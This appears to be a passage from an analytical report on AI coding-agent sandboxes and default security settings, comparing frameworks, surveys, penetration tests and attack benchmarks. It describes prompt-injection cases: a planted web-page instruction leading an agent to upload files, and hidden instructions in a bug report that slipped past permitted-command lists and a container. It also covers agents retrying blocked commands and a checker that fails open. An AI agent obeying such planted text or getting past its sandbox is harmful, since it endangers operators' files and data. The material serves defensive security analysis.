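| Setting up tools, settings and logins from scratch | 8 |
| Getting ports or networking to work | 8 |
| Sharing files with the host | 7 |
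| Managing several sandboxes | 5 |
| Initial installation | 5 |
| Slow performance | 4 |
| Sandbox crashes | 3 |
| Different operating systems inside and outside | 3 |
| Usual tools not working inside | 2 |

The counts are too small to rank these problems reliably. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty, but current users are the people most likely to have found a setup that suits them.

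Agents can also waste time by misunderstanding why a command failed. When Cursor's developers tested their sandbox, agents repeatedly retried blocked commands without requesting more access. The developers changed the error messages to identify the restriction and sometimes suggest asking for permission. According to Haugland, agents then recovered much better. This suggests that clearer messages can reduce debugging without weakening the sandbox.

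Cursor reports that its sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, so a sandbox can also save time. Anthropic similarly reports 84% fewer prompts in Claude Code. Neither figure accounts for the time people spent fixing sandbox problems.

Automating the setup still leaves the user some work. *Coding Agents in KVM* (Nagashima, 2026) presents KVM-Agent, which creates a full Ubuntu virtual machine with several coding agents already installed. The agent has administrator rights in the virtual machine, so it can install compilers and repair packages without asking. But the user still has to log in to services, choose the agent's permissions, and keep a second operating system up to date. If an attacker takes over the virtual machine, the user must delete it and revoke any access tokens the attacker may have stolen.

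### What a better default would change

A sandbox that is active from installation would protect the 21 people in Prasakis's survey who had never considered one and help the 11 who knew of no good options. The code editor Zed takes this approach. By default, its agent's terminal cannot write outside the project folders, change the `.git` folder or make network requests.

For other agents, changing a default setting would not be enough. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of 11 coding agents, finds that OpenCode relies on permission rules and has no sandbox. Users who want one have to find a separate product.

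A built-in sandbox would remove most of the installation work. If it used the operating system's own restrictions, as Seatbelt does, developers could also keep their existing tools and would not need memory for a second operating system. However, the agent's programs would still share the host's kernel, which Prasakis chose microVMs to avoid. He leaves open whether Seatbelt is less secure in practice, because that depends on the kind of attack.

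*Tide* (2026) explains that hosted platforms run each agent in its own microVM, away from the user's device. The developer doesn't have to install a sandbox or set aside memory for it, but does have to trust the platform's provider with the project. The agent also cannot use programs on the developer's own computer.

Developers would still have to decide what an agent can access, whatever the default. A developer may need the agent to reach a package registry, a test database or a private repository, and the sandbox's maker can't know in advance which of these is safe. Nagashima leaves internet access on because agents need to download software and data, and accepts that a manipulated agent can use the same connection to send files out. Zed blocks network requests by default, so developers have to decide which exceptions to allow.

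A default sandbox may also make people less careful with those decisions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. Some interviewees said they paid less attention to requests there. That is reasonable when a command can damage only a disposable copy of a project, but in a sandbox like SideKernel, with the original project folder mounted and the network open, the same command could delete the developer's work or send it to a stranger.

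## Why the same feature list gives different security

OpenClaw, Hermes, Codex and NemoClaw can all run commands in a sandbox, and all have some way to ask a person for approval, so a feature list would show both features for all four. With default settings, however, they protect the operator very differently, as two harmful actions show.

### Two harmful actions at the default settings

In one case, an agent working in a project folder gets a path wrong and runs `rm -rf` on a folder of family photos elsewhere in the operator's home directory. In the other, the agent reads a web page with a planted instruction and runs a command that uploads a folder of ordinary documents to an unapproved address. A well-trained model might refuse either command, but the table covers only the framework's own controls once the model has decided to go ahead.

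| Framework at its defaults | Deleting the photos | Uploading the documents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | No control acts, and the command runs on the host | No control acts |
| Hermes | A pattern check flags the command, and a second model allows it, refuses it or asks the operator | No control acts, because the documented patterns don't cover ordinary documents |
| Codex, in a project under version control | The sandbox blocks the deletion, and Codex may ask the user to allow it | The sandbox blocks the connection, and Codex may ask the user to allow it |
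| NemoClaw | The photos aren't in the sandbox, so there is nothing to delete | OpenShell blocks the connection until the operator approves the address |

Hermes does better than OpenClaw on the deletion but not on the upload, so how even these two frameworks compare depends on the action. Hermes's pattern check can also miss a Python script that deletes the same folder, while the limits in Codex and NemoClaw apply to scripts too.

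The protection in the last two rows isn't absolute, because a Codex user can approve the blocked command and a NemoClaw operator may have copied the photos into the sandbox.

OpenClaw can also run its commands in OpenShell, so the first and last rows could involve the same agent and sandbox software. The rows differ in whether the sandbox is running when the first harmful command arrives.

### A simple model of what a default is worth

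Three quantities determine how much a control protects a framework's users as a group:

- **Activation** is the share of installations in which the control is on.
- **Coverage** is the share of harmful actions that the control applies to. A sandbox around shell commands, for example, doesn't cover a separate mail tool.
- **Effectiveness** is the share of covered actions that the control stops.

If these are independent of one another, the share of all harmful actions stopped is:

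activation × coverage × effectiveness

Suppose a hypothetical sandbox covers 90% of harmful actions and stops 95% of the ones it covers. If 10% of operators turn it on, it stops 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 9% of harmful actions. The same sandbox, with the same entry on a feature list, stops about 77% if it is on from installation and 90% of operators keep it on.

Under this model, developers may stop more harmful actions by increasing activation than by improving the sandbox. With 10% activation, even a perfect sandbox would stop only 10% of harmful actions. Raising activation to 12% would stop slightly more than that with the existing sandbox.

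The independence assumption, that harmful actions are equally common in installations with and without the sandbox, is questionable. The operators who turn the sandbox on may be the ones whose agents read strangers' email. If the 10% who opted in faced 30% of all harmful actions, their sandboxes would stop about 26% of the total. These operators may instead be unusually careful, with agents that rarely meet an attack. If they faced only 5% of harmful actions, the figure would fall to about 4%. It is hard to say which effect is larger. The model also counts every harmful action equally, although losing a temporary file matters much less than losing a password.

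A secure default loses its advantage if people switch it off. If a sandbox breaks so many tools that only 10% of operators keep it on, it stops 9% of harmful actions, the same as an off-by-default sandbox that 10% turn on. A weaker control that people tolerate can then stop more. For example, a lighter sandbox that covers 70% of harmful actions, stops 80% of those and stays on in 90% of installations would stop about 50% of all harmful actions. The stronger sandbox would match that only if at least 59% of operators kept it on.

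People switch off defaults that get in their way, as Claude Code users do when they bypass its permission checks. It is uncertain how often protections are actually on, because neither the OpenClaw files on GitHub nor Prasakis's survey comes from a representative sample of operators. A protection can also be off without anyone changing a setting, as when AutoGen can't find Docker and runs code on the host.

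### Controls that are on but stop little

High activation doesn't help much if the control is weak. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests in which their team at IBM Research attacked proprietary agent products in 2025 to find weaknesses that the developers could fix.

One product was an assistant that diagnosed bugs reported on GitHub. It started work only after a person tagged a report, it could run only commands on a permitted list, and it ran in a container. All three controls were active, and the testers got past them:

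- They hid instructions in a bug report where the agent could read them but the person tagging it could not see them.
- Some of the permitted commands could start other programs.
- The container could reach the internet and internal storage that held copies of other repositories.

The developers had treated the tag as consent to anything the agent did. In the model's terms, every installation had human approval, but the approval covered far more than the person could judge.

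The other product let users build their own agents and ran their code in a container too. That container did not limit outbound traffic, and its storage kept data from earlier sessions, which another user might have been able to read.

Two products are too few to establish how common such weaknesses are. The testers could also see the assistant's source code, although Eykholt and colleagues say this only sped up the work. The findings do show why "runs in a container" isn't enough information to estimate effectiveness, since an operator also needs to know what the container can reach.

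### OpenClaw and five products built on it

Comparing similar frameworks might show how much their design matters. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw and five commercial products based on it with 205 test cases in 13 categories, including reconnaissance, stealing credentials, sending data out and destroying files.

| System | Maker | Model in the test | Successful attacks out of 205 |
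|---|---|---|---|
| QClaw | Tencent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 113 (55.1%) |
| AutoClaw | Zhipu AI | GLM-4.6V | 102 (49.8%) |
| KimiClaw | Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | 84 (41.0%) |
| ArkClaw | Volcano Engine | Not stated | 61 (29.8%) |
| OpenClaw | OpenClaw Foundation | Kimi K2.5 | 50 (24.4%) |
| OpenClaw | OpenClaw Foundation | GPT-5.4 mini | 40 (19.5%) |
| MaxClaw | MiniMax | Not stated | 33 (16.1%) |

These percentages are the number of successful attacks on each system divided by 205 cases. The paper's overall table gives slightly lower figures, such as 54.85% for QClaw, which match a total of 206 cases.

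The ranking can't show which framework is safest, because the researchers didn't hold the model or the configuration constant. QClaw ran with one company's model and AutoClaw with another's. The operating systems also differed, since many of AutoClaw's example commands are for Windows and most of the other frameworks' commands are for Linux. The paper doesn't list each system's approval and sandbox settings, so readers can't trace the results to a default.

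OpenClaw and KimiClaw are the only pair with the same named model, Kimi K2.5. With it, 50 attacks succeeded against OpenClaw and 84 against KimiClaw. Wang, Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to the framework, suggesting that KimiClaw coordinates its tools more deeply and has more permissive runtime behaviour. That is plausible, and chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap this large. But KimiClaw is built on OpenClaw and adds a connection to Moonshot's website, its own tools and a filter for sensitive words. The test doesn't show which of these changes mattered.

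KimiClaw did worse than OpenClaw overall but better at preventing data theft. It allowed 8 of 12 attempts to move to other computers on the network, compared with 1 of 12 for OpenClaw on the same model. But none of the 15 attempts to send data out succeeded against KimiClaw, while three did against OpenClaw. An operator who mainly fears data theft could reasonably prefer KimiClaw.

The definition of a successful attack is also a problem, because the examples include commands that list network settings or running services. A sandbox normally lets an agent run such commands inside it, so many of these successes show that the agent obeyed without showing that it harmed anything the operator cares about.

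This may partly explain QClaw's result. According to the paper, Tencent wraps QClaw in a security sandbox, yet attacks on QClaw had the highest success rate. The paper does credit QClaw with good protection when tools run, counting only 17 successful attacks in 84 cases, but its results for the five categories in that group add up to 47. The 17 may be a copying error, since MaxClaw has the same figure.

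### Why projects with containers score higher

*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Hu, 2026) compared the designs of 70 agent projects without attacking them. The sample, fixed on 23 March 2026, includes OpenClaw, Hermes, Codex and NemoClaw. AI agents helped search the code and documents, and human researchers made the final judgments. The researchers also audited 15 of the projects and initially agreed on 94% of the entries.

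Hu found that every project with container isolation also had a policy engine, which checks actions against written rules. Only 23% of the projects without containers had one. The average security score was 4.5 for projects with containers, 3.2 for those that run commands in a separate process and 2.1 for those with no isolation.

These are correlations, and Hu says that they don't establish causes. A team building for large companies may add both containers and a policy engine because its customers ask for them. Hu also found that large projects made an average of 6.2 of the design choices in the study, while small projects made 2.3. Adding a container to a small project wouldn't give it the other protections that large projects tend to have.

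The security scores are even harder to interpret because Hu doesn't define their scale or explain how they were calculated. If isolation itself earns points, projects with containers score higher by definition. The scores also don't measure how many attacks a project stops.

Some of Hu's statistics can't be right as defined. Hu gives 0.89 as the share of projects with both containers and structured security controls, but only 31% have containers. Hu also reports that the two features occur together 3.4 times as often as they would by chance, but the percentages for policy engines imply a ratio of about 2.1.

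Hu recorded which mechanisms a project has but not whether they are on, which is the main problem for questions about defaults. Hu labels OpenClaw's safety "Enterprise", the same as Claude Code's, although OpenClaw's sandbox is off until the operator turns it on. Docker's own agent, which Hu describes as built around container execution, gets the apparently lower label "Advanced".

### Tests that change only the framework

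A better experiment changes the framework and keeps the model and the attacks the same, because differences between models can easily hide the framework's effect. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) tested OpenClaw with six models and no added defence. With Claude Opus 4.6, 83% of attacks failed, but with DeepSeek V3.2 only 17% did. The study attributes the difference mainly to the models' safety training.

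Several 2026 benchmarks ran the same models in more than one framework. *LITMUS* (2026) tested six models in both OpenClaw and Hermes, and which framework was safer depended on the model. Attacks on GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 58.12% of the time in OpenClaw and 34.47% in Hermes, while attacks on Qwen3.6-plus succeeded 55.84% of the time in OpenClaw and 76.07% in Hermes. On average, changing the framework moved a model's attack success rate by about 12 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst models was larger, at 31 points in OpenClaw and 42 in Hermes.

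*HarnessRisk* (2026) found a larger effect in some cases, with the attack success rate for the same model differing more than fourfold between frameworks. GLM-5.2 was the safest model in Nanobot, another open-source agent, but MiniMax M3 was the safest in OpenClaw and Hermes. Choosing the safest model and the safest framework separately therefore may not give an operator the safest pair.

*HarnessSafe* (2026) looked at attacks that persist in places such as an agent's stored state, and scored how well each combination of agent framework and model contained them. Both the framework and the model affected the score. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the containment score was 39.4 in Claude Code and 62.3 in Codex. Within Claude Code, scores ranged from 22.7 to 58.7 depending on the model.

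In a pilot with Google's small Flash-Lite model, *ClawsBench* (2026) found that Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, took unsafe actions 2.7 times as often as OpenClaw while completing a similar share of tasks. The researchers read both programs' source code and attributed the gap to Gemini CLI's safety checker, which lets an action through when the checker itself fails. The survey of 21 production systems had classed Gemini CLI as closed by default based on its documentation, but a framework that looks closed can still fail open if its checker is missing or broken.

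That explanation is uncertain. *ClawsBench* describes OpenClaw as refusing commands by default, which doesn't match OpenClaw's later documentation. The researchers may have tested an older version or a stricter configuration. They also don't appear to have repaired Gemini CLI's checker and repeated the test, which would have shown how much of the gap the faulty checker caused.

A low attack rate can also come from an agent that does very little. In *Boiling the Frog* (2026), moving GPT-5.3 Codex from the benchmark's own framework to Codex cut the attack success rate from 23.1% to 3.8%. But a second score, which also gives credit for making harmless changes, fell to 0.6% because the agent rarely made any. Moving Claude Haiku to Claude Code raised the rate of harmless changes from 65.0% to 70.9%, but also raised the rate of unsafe changes from 19.2% to 23.7%.

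These experiments are fairer than the comparison of OpenClaw's variants, but switching frameworks still changes the prompts, tools and protections together. A test of a default would run the same tasks on one framework with one model, once with the shipped settings and once with the sandbox on. It would need to count completed tasks as well as harmful actions, because operators are likely to turn off a sandbox that stops the agent from working.

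### What OpenClaw's comparison with Hermes can and can't tell operators

OpenClaw's maintainers, who have a stake in the result, turned their August review of Hermes's source code into a table comparing the two products on 15 properties. Some rows cover security topics such as policies and password handling, while others cover software updates, governance and funding.

At the default settings, Hermes checks the command that would delete the photos and OpenClaw runs it, yet a reader of the table's policy row could easily conclude that OpenClaw is stricter. OpenClaw's entry lists a structural tool policy and "deterministic denial", meaning that the software refuses a forbidden action regardless of the model's output. Hermes's entry describes a model that reviews flagged commands after fixed and configured prohibitions are applied.

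The entry for OpenClaw is correct in that an operator can configure it to refuse every shell command. The maintainers also say that they compare "configured architectures, not default security certifications" and that sandboxing is off. But readers have to combine several statements to work out what a new installation does. A column for the default state would make the table more useful.

The same page lists seven properties that an agent for businesses should have, including running commands separately from the trusted gateway and giving people limited roles. OpenClaw supports both, but a new installation has neither until the operator configures the sandbox and the strict default role.

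Advisory counts are an even worse way to rank OpenClaw and Hermes. On 27 August 2026, OpenClaw's public repository listed 647 security advisories and Hermes's listed none. Other organisations had published vulnerability records for Hermes, so the zero doesn't mean nobody had found a flaw. OpenClaw's maintainers say the counts are not a comparative safety score.

The number of advisories depends on how many flaws a program has, how many people look for them and how many findings the project publishes. The two projects also differ in which bypasses they count as vulnerabilities rather than ordinary bugs.

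The counts also leave out harmful actions that the default settings allow, which matter most when judging defaults. If OpenClaw deletes the photos or uploads the documents on a new installation, it is working as designed. Neither event would normally lead to an advisory, and fixing every listed flaw might not prevent either one.

### The best case for configurable security

Adjustable settings can still suit skilled operators, because the model describes only the average across all installations. Someone who understands OpenClaw's settings can turn on the sandbox before giving the agent any work, which makes activation 100% for their own installation. Another operator may run OpenClaw on a separate computer with no valuable files or accounts, where a sandbox would add some further protection but might mostly break tools.

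Security needs also vary more than a fixed policy can easily handle. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) generates different security rules for each model and type of work. On one benchmark, its rules cut the success rate of direct attacks from 50.9% to 12.6%, and of indirect attacks from 40.4% to 7.4%. The agents' score for useful work fell by an average of 3.3 points. With two fixed defences, direct attacks still succeeded more than 44% of the time, and a third lowered the useful-work score by more than 20 points.

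The generated rules show why one policy fits poorly across different tasks and models. They protected particular paths and checked what commands would do for file work, and tracked earlier transactions for financial work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed light rules, while GLM-5, which was less safe, needed more fixed checks. This is good evidence for adjustable security, but an automated process developed the rules, and most operators couldn't write them by hand. A framework's maker could also ship them as defaults for common models and tasks.

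The strongest argument is probably the risk that operators who can't get their work done will turn the sandbox off or switch to a framework without one. Those who switch no longer count in the first framework's activation rate, so the rate could look excellent while many former users have no protection.

The sandbox can still be on by default. A skilled operator can loosen a secure default if the framework makes that easy and explains the risk. An inexperienced operator is much less likely to tighten an insecure one, because they may not know the setting exists. The person who has to change the setting should usually be the one who understands it.

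Letting operators make small exceptions is especially valuable here. Suppose half of operators keep the illustrative sandbox as it is, 40% need access to one more folder or service, and 10% turn it off. If exceptions reduce coverage from 90% to 60% for the 40% who need them, the sandbox still stops about 66% of harmful actions overall. If the framework offers only an off switch and those operators use it, the figure falls to about 43%.
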